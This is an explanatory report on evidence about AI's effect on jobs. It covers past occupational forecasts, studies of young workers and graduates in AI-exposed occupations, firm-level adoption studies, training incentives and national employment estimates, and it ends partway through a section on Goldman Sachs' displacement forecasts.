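The advice was more harmful than the forecast behind it. In the United States, medical school and radiology training together take about nine years, so a student who gave up on radiology in 2016, when about to start medical school, would otherwise have qualified in about 2025, during the shortage. The shortage doesn't guarantee that radiology is a safe choice for a student starting now, who would qualify in about 2035. Anyone giving such advice needs to forecast demand and regulation as well as AI's capabilities.

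### How well official outlooks predicted decline

Famous forecasts are a biased sample, since people remember the ones that failed badly. The US government's less dramatic job forecasts offer a fairer test. It published its first Occupational Outlook in 1946 to help veterans choose careers, and has updated it every few years since. Its reasoning could be quite specific. In the 1950s it expected more work for archaeologists because the new highways would unearth artefacts, and in the 1970s it expected less work for barbers because men were growing their hair.

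The economist Maxim Massenkoff's 2025 study *How predictable is job destruction?* compared the outlooks from the 1940s to the 1990s with what later happened to each occupation. According to NPR's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), the third of occupations with the most promising outlooks grew by an average of 57% over the next two decades, while the third with the least promising outlooks grew by 12%. These increases are equivalent to annual growth of 2.3% and 0.6%.

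The outlooks therefore helped people tell growing occupations from stagnant ones, but they were less helpful for predicting which jobs would disappear, because even the occupations with the worst prospects grew on average. One outlook from the 1940s said that the number of telegraph operators probably wouldn't fall sharply enough to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs. NPR's presenters count that forecast as wrong.

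Much of this success came from continuing past trends. Massenkoff and McCrory write that the official outlooks added little to a simple extrapolation, and Massenkoff told NPR that they beat it only "a little bit". Extrapolation worked because occupations usually change slowly. It would fail if AI broke the trend, and there is no past trend for AI's effects.

In its latest evaluation of its own forecasts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that it had correctly predicted whether an occupational group would grow or shrink almost 70% of the time. But if 70% of groups grew, predicting growth for all of them would have been just as accurate.

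The outlooks have also underestimated the size of changes. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the Bureau often got the direction right, but that the total shift between occupations was two to three times what it had forecast. It expected the number of data scientists to grow by 23%, but the number grew by 553%, leaving more than five times as many as forecast.

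Past forecasters underestimated the growth of expert work in particular. In 1981 the Bureau expected professional, technical and managerial jobs to provide 28% of US employment growth between 1978 and 1990, but they provided 52%. It expected machine operators, labourers and service workers to provide 34%, but they provided 9%. This fits Autor's argument that computers made professionals' judgement more valuable. AI may not have the same effect.

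### Amodei's forecast, halfway through

Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, six months after the early end of that range. The late end is still three and a half years away, so the forecast could still come true.

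Lichtenberg quotes Richard Hanania's view that it takes a real effort to see any progress towards Amodei's figures. That is a fair description of the unemployment rate, but slow progress so far is weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast than it seems. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* points out that his scenario begins with partial automation and fewer entry-level hires. People who expect a mild outcome predict much the same for the next few years. Unemployment can also rise quickly, as it did in the recession of 2007 to 2009, when it doubled from 5% to 10%.

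Still, the numbers Amodei named are very large. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise from 4% to 10% unemployment would put about ten million more people out of work, or roughly 250,000 more every month from now until May 2030. Massenkoff and McCrory, economists who work for Amodei, calculated that unemployment would rise from 4% to 13% if employers laid off every worker in the tenth of the workforce most exposed to AI. Amodei's range therefore implies something close to the loss of all those jobs, with few of the workers finding other work.

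Employers could eliminate half of entry-level jobs much more easily, because people don't stay in them for long. If a third of the people in these jobs are promoted or leave each year and employers replace only half of them, the number of jobs falls by a sixth a year. If employers began today, it would be down by about 47% in May 2030, without layoffs. By comparison, the number of jobs developing photographs took five years to fall by half, even as the technology became obsolete.

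Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear without unemployment reaching 10%. If those jobs made up a tenth of all employment, losing half of them would raise the unemployment rate by at most about five percentage points, for example from 4% to 9%. The rise would be smaller if some graduates stayed at university or took other work. Reaching Amodei's range would also require job losses among experienced staff, or a recession at the same time.

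## Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI

Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs, where economists have found the clearest change in employment since ChatGPT came out. Much of the evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Its monthly records cover enough people for economists to study small groups, such as programmers in their early twenties, that government surveys can't measure precisely.

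In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using estimates by Eloundou and co-authors, and compare each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had exposed jobs in 2022, there would now be 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest, but there are only 89:

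shortfall = 1 − 89 / 110 = 19%

Older workers show no comparable gap. There is also no sign of economy-wide displacement, since total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Part of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't measure the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated. A graduate who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one widens the gap by leaving one fewer worker in the exposed group and adding one to the other. If two groups have 100 workers each and five people move from one to the other, the first group ends up 9.5% smaller than the second (1 − 95 / 105), though nobody is out of work. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9%.

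### How the estimate changed between versions

| Version | Data up to | Headline gap | Gap on the simple measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | not given |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | 19% |

The headline figures, which rise from 13% to 19%, are not directly comparable because the method changed. The first two come from a regression that compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effects of events that hit the whole firm, such as a lost contract. The 19% comes from the simple comparison above, which shows the gap growing by four percentage points in 11 months.

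The within-firm result has become less certain. It was one of six main findings in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), but it isn't one of the six in the 2026 revision. The revision puts the August 2025 estimate of the fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations at about 11%, slightly below the headline figure. The same method applied to the new data gives a fall of about 5%, which is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth has changed little, at about 12% compared with 10% before. Looser rules about which firms to include give significant falls of roughly 7% and 11% for the two groups. Some of the change comes from better matching of job titles to occupations, so the estimate is sensitive to such choices.

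### Fewer hires, similar pay

Employers have created this gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers' departures have fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, so layoffs can't explain the difference. One would expect this if firms find it cheaper to leave vacancies unfilled than to dismiss people.

Employment of young workers also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude as automation if the user hands over a task, and as complementary use if the user works on it with the model. In occupations where the share of automation is one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by about ten percentage points less. The difference shrinks to about four points at ages 26 to 30 and almost disappears after 40. Complementary use isn't associated with slower employment growth among young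 workers, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where it was more common.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this their most direct evidence of how AI might be causing the gap. It's hard to see why high interest rates, for example, would hurt young people only in jobs where Claude users delegate whole tasks. But Claude's users aren't typical workers, so any measure based on them is less reliable.

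Base pay has changed little by comparison. Young workers' real starting pay is not obviously related to AI exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. But Azar and colleagues found that pay in exposed jobs had fallen behind pay in other jobs.

### What else could explain the gap

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure. The table shows how far employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell below growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for some of these differences. The data come from firms with records going back to 2018.

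| Adjusting for | Difference in growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points (weakly significant) |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the occupations most hurt by high rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on software or finance.

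The end of the pandemic hiring boom is a better explanation for the early part of the fall. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, was 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom and had happened by November 2022, which leaves 17 points to explain. Excluding technology firms and computer occupations changes the result little, so a slump in the technology industry can't account for those 17 points.

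Still, employment of young people in exposed jobs was already falling behind before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and whatever caused that may have continued afterwards. In the 2025 version of their paper, the Stanford economists wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment in earlier years. They now accept that some of the trends had already diverged.

David Deming, an economist at Harvard, thinks remote work is a more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring than AI. He says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Beginners are harder to train remotely, so firms that go remote may prefer experienced staff. OPB also cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that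 AI didn't explain the rise in young workers' unemployment.

Lambert and Schindler found that most of the link between AI and junior hiring disappears once they account for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equations on ADP's records, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work disappeared. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts, and identified juniors by seniority instead of age. Until someone works out why the two datasets give different results, remote work remains a serious alternative to AI as an explanation for changes in junior hiring.

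Adjusting for education makes the most difference, roughly halving the gap. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would hurt them most in occupations that require degrees, and these tend to be exposed to AI. In that case the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's own effect. It is hard to tell from the data which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. A gap also appears among occupations with few graduates, which is some evidence that AI contributes to it.

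Some critics, including Torsten Slok of Apollo (Fortune, 2026), think the cause is that employers are hiring and firing very few people. This hurts the young most, because they don't have jobs to hold on to. Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." That is a fair answer to anyone who expected the gap to close by itself, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Whether the gap exists outside ADP's clients

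ADP's clients are larger than the average US firm, and their staff are more exposed to AI. In a large government survey, employment of young workers between 2022 and 2024 grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. That difference is indistinguishable from zero. In ADP's records, the difference was 13.2 points.

The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the difference is 21 points in the survey and 23 in ADP's records. Their results differ mainly for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The Stanford result is therefore more believable for office work than for the whole economy. Some young people's jobs may also have moved to small new firms, which ADP's records mostly miss.

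In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found in government records that industries more exposed to AI were hiring fewer people early in their careers. The pattern appears in most sectors, and the timing is consistent with ChatGPT having an immediate effect, although some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their results are descriptive and don't yet establish whether AI caused the gap. AI probably explains some of it, particularly the part that has opened since 2023. The evidence doesn't show how much, so it is a mistake to quote 19% as the effect of AI.

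### Graduates with exposed majors

If a young person can't find work as a programmer and becomes a waiter, payroll data sorted by occupation would count them only as a waiter. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoid this problem by classifying people by what they studied. They measure a major's exposure to AI from the jobs its recent graduates used to take, then use official records to follow graduates into whatever work they find.

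*Graduating into Disruption* (2026) finds that the new graduates most exposed to AI became five percentage points less likely to find work initially, and that their initial earnings fell by 13%. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compares this with graduating into a major recession, especially for computer science graduates.

Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in shops, hotels and restaurants instead of information and professional services. If 20 out of 100 graduates take $35,000 shop jobs instead of $80,000 software jobs, average earnings fall by 11% even if software pay doesn't change. The 13% fall in graduates' earnings therefore doesn't measure the change in pay for their expertise.

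Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that the most exposed group's earnings had already weakened before ChatGPT, so earlier trends complicate this study's results, as they do the Stanford study's. The losses shrink as graduates move to better jobs, but they don't disappear within the study period. The two Census Bureau studies use different records but are not fully independent, because Tucker worked on both. Using university surveys of new alumni, The Economist also found that graduates in exposed fields had done markedly worse since 2022.

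### Why graduate unemployment may not show it

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in those months because so many graduates start looking for work at once. They also thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough firms used AI for an effect to show.

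Fairlie and Wu studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group had not risen significantly, whether compared with the previous four summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but aren't looking for one. Including them raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of a link between unemployment and remote work.

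| Study | Who | What it measures | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | Number employed | Same age in less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall |
| Orr and colleagues | New graduates with the most exposed majors | Finding work; earnings | Graduates with less exposed majors | −5 points; −13% |
| Fairlie and Wu | All graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment in summer | Earlier summers, older graduates, young non-graduates | No significant rise |

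These results can all be correct. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 young graduates would normally work in exposed jobs, and that employers now hire 76 (19%) fewer of them. If 60 of those 76 find other work, ten return to university and six are unemployed, the unemployment rate rises by only about 0.6 percentage points. A rise that small is easy to miss in a household survey that includes few recent graduates. The 60 who find other work may earn much less than they expected, but they don't count as unemployed.

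If AI was already reducing junior hiring in 2023, comparing 2026 with the earlier summers understates its total effect, because those summers include some of it. Young people without degrees are also an imperfect comparison group, since AI can do some of their work, such as customer service. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* has the same problem when it treats rising unemployment among young people both with and without degrees as a sign that AI probably isn't the cause.

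Fairlie and Wu's survey rules out the most dramatic claims, because it would have shown if AI had shut most new graduates out of work by the summer of 2026. Economists have also compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, for example in Denmark. This method doesn't rely on exposure scores, but the firms that adopted AI first may differ from the others in ways that also affect employment.

### Who will train the next experts

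Junior lawyers become senior lawyers partly by reviewing contracts, which AI can now do. If firms hire fewer juniors today, there may be fewer experts in ten or twenty years.

Firms have a weak incentive to prevent this. They are reluctant to pay for skills their staff could take to a competitor. Professions get round the problem by having juniors do routine work in exchange for training. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. If AI does the reviews, the junior has much less to offer in return.

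Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this exchange. Their result depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the constant *e* (about 2.72), training juniors is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below *e*, training gets shorter and may stop.

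A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid during her training, can leave at any time to work for herself, and will produce Y a year when fully trained. If the firm taught her everything on the first day, she would leave on the second. So the firm teaches her gradually, just fast enough to make staying worthwhile. After t years of a training that lasts T years, her annual output is

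output = Y × e^(−r(T − t))

where r is the interest rate. The value of all her unpaid work to the firm, measured at the start, is

value = T × Y × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of a junior's work, but she starts out knowing less. The value is highest when T = 1 / r. Her output on the first day is then Y / e, or 37% of an expert's.

This plan doesn't change as long as a novice at the 37% level can outperform AI. Once AI outperforms her, the firm has to start her at a higher level and has less left to teach her. With an interest rate of 10%, the equations give these results.

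| Output of a novice who just outperforms AI | Leverage ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm, in years of an expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% of an expert's, or less | 2.72 or more | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 1.8 |

In the last row, the junior qualifies much sooner, but a firm that spends more than 1.8 years' worth of an expert's output on recruiting and teaching her would stop offering the training place. AI can also help by making experts more productive. If it doubled their output in the last row, the ratio would rise to 2.5, and training would again last about nine years. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between the two effects.

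The model assumes that juniors can't pay for their training with money. This fits law firms and consultancies better than medicine, where American students already borrow large sums to qualify. Kellogg Insight suggests other ways to keep training profitable, such as subsidies, contracts that keep trainees on lower pay for longer, and university courses that raise graduates' skills above what AI can do alone. AI might also speed up training. The assistant in Brynjolfsson's customer support study helped new agents catch up with experienced ones, though this doesn't show how much the new agents themselves learned.

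*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) estimates that automating between 5% and 30% of entry-level tasks would lower long-run growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, because novices would spend less time with experts. Ide presents this as an illustration, not a forecast. He assumes that about two-thirds of growth comes from people passing on practical knowledge, and he leaves out any new ideas that AI contributes.

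A shortage of experts would develop slowly. If careers last 35 years and a profession trains 20% fewer people for five years, it ends up with only about 3% fewer members. If the reduction is permanent, the shortage reaches 20% after 35 years. Experts who are already qualified would then be scarcer and could charge more, but only if AI still could not do their work, which is far from certain given how quickly it is improving.

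### Fewer computer science students

Students have also started to react. Computer science enrolment fell in 2026, and Goldman Sachs found that students were moving away from majors that lead to jobs exposed to AI, as Fortune reported in June.

According to Goldman, such shifts have historically taken a few years because students wait to see how older classmates fare and find it hard to change majors. Goldman adds that this one may be quicker because AI is so prominent in the news. But the Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no sign that students were avoiding exposed degrees as a whole.

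Most students who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, and nobody knows how many programmers employers will want then. The smaller classes will also make the effect of AI harder to measure, because having fewer young programmers would widen the gap in ADP's records even if employers wanted as many as before. Starting pay could help economists identify the cause, since a shortage of graduates should push it up and a lack of demand should push it down.

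## Employment in firms and in the economy as a whole

If AI is the reason young workers have fallen behind in exposed occupations, they should have fallen furthest behind at firms that use AI. Denmark is a good place to test this because its statistics office can link people's survey answers to monthly records of every job in the country.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, software development and customer support. About 43% had employers that encouraged them to use AI chatbots. The paper compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with other workplaces, before and after ChatGPT came out.

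Early-career employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as it did in the Stanford payroll study. But the decline didn't come from workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, where total employment, hiring of young people and departures changed in line with those at other workplaces. Chatbots didn't change their users' earnings or hours either, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%.

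One reason seems to be that workers put the time they saved into other tasks. Of the chatbot users, 85% said they did this, while fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some of the work was new, such as teachers checking whether a chatbot had written a pupil's homework.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline in junior jobs, but it leaves room for an effect because AI use didn't differ that much between the workplaces. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 7% of workers used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a company chatbot and trained staff, 28% did. If every daily user made 5% of a job unnecessary, employment would differ by only about 1% between the two kinds of workplace ((28% − 7%) × 5%), too little for a study of this precision to rule out.

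Firms may also have cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work, whether or not they had adopted it. If every firm did so equally, a comparison between firms would not detect it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this but point out that the 11 occupations they study have held steady at 20% of the country's working hours. That makes a large fall in these jobs across all firms unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a shift from junior to senior staff. The records also stop in December 2024, before AI agents were common.

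Chatbot users did become more likely to move into a new occupation, particularly IT support and office work. Over two years, the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Autor would expect this if AI gives people access to expertise they lack. But people often change occupation for better pay, so much of the difference may be unrelated to AI.

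### A comparison that gives opposite answers

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can be badly misleading. Its data cover 5,414 firms that employ 38% of US programmers, and record which of them had bought GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant.

After November 2022, technical hiring at firms that bought Copilot by mid-2025 fell by 10.1% relative to firms that didn't, while their technical workforce grew by 6.7% on the same comparison. Neither figure measures whether Copilot destroyed or created jobs. The firms that later bought it had hired unusually fast in 2021, which left them with more staff and made their later hiring look weak.

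To get round this, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews. All the firms already stored their code with GitHub, and the date of each firm's review had been set before Copilot went on sale to large firms. A firm was more likely to buy Copilot once its review came round, because its lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting. They could compare firms that had reached their review with similar firms that were still waiting.

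A year after the review, technical hiring at the average firm had slowed from about 55 people a quarter to 51. The review had led only about one firm in five to adopt Copilot, so the fall at those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29%, from 55 hires to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady and departures didn't change.

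Ordinary budget meetings probably don't explain the result, since the reviews didn't affect the hiring of accountants, and earlier reviews didn't affect technical hiring. The estimate covers only large firms that needed a review to prompt them, and Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Still, the estimate is better evidence of causation than any comparison based on exposure scores.

Even this drop in hiring barely shows in a firm's headcount. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is about 0.2% of an average workforce of 8,000, and Raymond and Dillon found no change in technical headcount within a year.

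### Who gains and who loses inside firms

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) look beyond programming, using 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Chandar also co-wrote the Stanford payroll study. They count a company as an AI adopter if it advertises jobs that involve using generative AI, then follow its foreign affiliates, whose local job markets probably had little influence on the parent company's decision to adopt.

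The model splits the change in demand for workers into two parts. AI makes the whole firm more productive, which affects demand for all its workers. It also changes the tasks each type of worker does, which can help one group and hurt another. The table shows how the two effects could combine at an imaginary firm.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Employed before AI | 40 | 60 |
| Effect of higher productivity | +5% | +5% |
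| Effect of changes in tasks | −5% | +5% |
| Employed after AI | 40 | 66 |

No junior at this firm has lost a job, but juniors' share of the workforce has fallen from 40% to 38%. The share would have fallen about as much if the firm had kept its 60 seniors and cut four juniors.

The results from the 41 countries are more like those in the table. Juniors' share of employment falls at affiliates of AI adopters, mainly because those affiliates employ more senior people, so juniors are not necessarily losing jobs. Total employment seems to grow slightly. Senior employment shifts towards occupations exposed to AI, while junior employment may be shifting away from them. Because AI is most useful in these occupations, the senior gains there support the idea that AI complements deep expertise, at least so far.

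In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) followed 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms in the United States. Junior employment declined at firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their business, relative to firms that did not. A firm that hires specialists to install AI probably uses it more heavily than one that only encourages chatbot use, which may explain why this result differs from the Danish one. Such a firm may also be reorganising for other reasons, which could itself affect junior employment. Raymond and Dillon avoid this problem by using contract dates.

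### Agents and job adverts

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots and programming assistants. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) try to measure the effect of agents without knowing which firms use them, by inferring each company's exposure from its share price.

OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. A response counts as agentic here if it ends with the model calling on outside software, for example to run code or query a database. In OpenRouter's records, agentic responses rose from 8.5% of traffic in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

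For each listed company, Borri and colleagues then estimate this equation over 26 weeks:

return on the company's shares = α + β × growth in agent use + γ × return on the whole market + ε

The company's exposure is β. With a β of 0.01, its shares gain an extra 0.36% in a week when agent use grows by 36%, a typical weekly swing. This measure relies on investors collectively knowing a good deal about which companies agents will affect. A high β means that a company's shares do well when agent use grows, so it doesn't mean investors expect agents to ruin the company.

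Among 1,784 companies, those with exposure one standard deviation higher had job adverts grow by 2.11% less over the next six months and by 3.20% less over nine. The average company posts 334 adverts a month, so 2.11% is about 42 fewer adverts per company over six months.

Borri and colleagues also studied job adverts after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a programming agent, in late September 2025. Exposure just before the release was unrelated to earlier growth in adverts. In the six months afterwards, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 4.73% lower growth. Adverts for non-senior jobs accounted for the fall, and those for senior jobs hardly changed.

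The timing is the strongest evidence that agents caused the result. But that conclusion is valid only if high- and low-exposure companies would otherwise have kept advertising jobs at the same rate, which nobody can check for the months after the release. The measure of exposure, a β estimated from 26 weeks of share prices, is also noisy and may reflect other events in those weeks. Still, companies with higher exposure later mentioned AI agents slightly more often in their official filings. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the chance of a mention by 1.4 percentage points, from an average of 5.5%.

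Borri and colleagues found no consistent pattern of job adverts falling more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, whichever of three exposure scores they used. This is puzzling, because adverts should have fallen most in those occupations if agents were taking over tasks. After the release, adverts fell by an estimated 2.8% for production and transport jobs and 2.3% for management and professional ones. They hardly fell at high-tech and telecom companies.

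That looks more like some companies hiring fewer people of many kinds than like agents doing the work. These companies might be saving money to spend on AI, or waiting to see what it can do. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, lists uncertainty among the ways AI could affect the labour market without automating anything.

A fall in job adverts doesn't necessarily mean a fall in employment, because a company needs fewer adverts to stay the same size when fewer of its staff leave. Advertised pay didn't fall at the exposed companies, but this is weak evidence that expertise has kept its value, because the average included fewer junior jobs, which would tend to raise it.

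### What national figures show

Even a correct estimate of how AI affects employment at one firm can't be scaled up to the whole economy, because people who lose work there may find it at another firm. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) reports that firms are replacing some of their spending on labour with AI at a twentieth of the cost or less, but notes that total demand for labour could still be rising.

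The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks for AI's effect in the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the most exposed jobs should make up a shrinking share of employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that this share stayed remarkably steady in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) reports that the overall mix of occupations was changing much as it had when personal computers and the internet arrived.

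A year later, the Budget Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). But the occupational mix doesn't show changes within an occupation. If law firms replace junior lawyers with senior ones, for example, lawyers' share of employment stays the same.

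In a March 2026 study, the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment rates among workers in occupations highly exposed to AI and workers whose jobs AI barely affects. The gap between the two rates had changed by a small and statistically insignificant amount since late 2022, according to Digital Applied (2026). Berger notes that software developers' share of US employment has risen over the past year, although AI has probably changed their work more than anyone else's.

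The most alarming national estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the organisation RAISE US. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers think employers never hired the missing workers. In the year to June 2026, the share of job adverts that were for entry-level roles was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but barely changed in the broader economy.

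The estimate of 1.5 million depends heavily on the trend. If the trend had continued, there would be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs today, instead of the actual 31.9 million. If growth since 2019 would have been half a percentage point a year slower than before even without AI, the gap shrinks to about 0.4 million, and at 0.7 points slower it disappears. Slower growth is plausible because a large generation of workers has been retiring. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes.

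The fall of about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023 is a more reliable figure because it doesn't depend on estimating a trend. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. But April 2023 came soon after the hiring boom, so some of the fall would probably have happened without AI.

### Whether unemployment would reveal the losses

Those 700,000 jobs are about 2% of white-collar employment, which is itself about a fifth of US employment. Suppose AI had eliminated all of them. The effect on unemployment would be at most

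share of workers in exposed occupations × share of them who lose their jobs = 20% × 2% = 0.4 percentage points

It would reach 0.4 points only if none of these people found other work, retired or went back to university.

A 0.4-point change in the unemployment rate is easy to miss. US unemployment was 3.4% in April 2023, about 4.5% in late 2025 and 4% in November 2026, so it has risen and fallen by more than that without a recession. The survey behind these figures can't reliably detect a monthly change smaller than about 0.2 points, and job losses spread evenly over three years would add only about 0.01 points a month.

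The answer also depends on how many jobs count as exposed to AI. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, fewer than 10% of workers are in occupations with an exposure score of at least 0.4, and 40% are in occupations with no measured exposure.

| Workers in exposed occupations | Share of them who lose their jobs | Largest possible rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
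| 10% | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 2% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 10% | 2 points |

A two-point rise in unemployment would be hard to miss in an otherwise growing economy. Low unemployment is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't put a tenth of exposed workers out of work for long, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI has put 2% of them out of work.

Economists can detect smaller losses by comparing workers exposed to AI with everyone else, as Massenkoff and McCrory did. If 2% of exposed workers lose their jobs, unemployment in that group rises by up to two percentage points, five times as much as in the whole economy. But official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't count as an exposed worker, even if she is applying to software companies.

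## How forecasters estimate when AI will cost jobs

The employment data so far come from an economy in which AI saves about 2% of working hours. To estimate what will happen when it saves much more, forecasters have used economic models, surveys of experts, open forecasting contests and extrapolations of AI's abilities. The results range from slow growth in employment over the next decade to a roughly even chance that AI will be able to do all office work by the end of 2027. Both could be right, because the first is about jobs and the second is about what AI can do.

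### Goldman's estimate, from productivity to lost jobs

Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate a quarter of all US work hours, according to Fortune (2026). They assume that firms will produce about 15% more per hour of work once they have fully adopted AI. They then use the number of jobs that earlier technologies displaced for a given gain in productivity to reach their central estimate, that AI will displace 6% to 7% of workers.

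A 15% productivity gain would let firms produce today's output with 13% fewer hours (1 − 1 / 1.15), about six times what AI saves now. Estimated displacement is only half of that 13%, presumably because firms have used part of their past gains to produce more.

The estimate dates from August 2025. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) gives a range of 3% to 14% under other assumptions. The economists also ranked occupations by risk, based on how repetitive the tasks are, how much harm AI's mistakes would do and how closely the tasks depend on one another. Air traffic controllers are among the least at risk and accountants among the most, although Garicano uses accountants as his example of a job that is hard to split up.

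By June 2026 Briggs had raised his estimate of the share of workers AI would displace from 6.5% to about 9%, or 15 million workers over a decade. In October he wrote that AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%, as Lichtenberg reports. He still assumed a productivity gain of 15%. Goldman raised its estimate because it now expects the same productivity gain to displace about 40% more workers (9 / 6.5), not because AI had improved.

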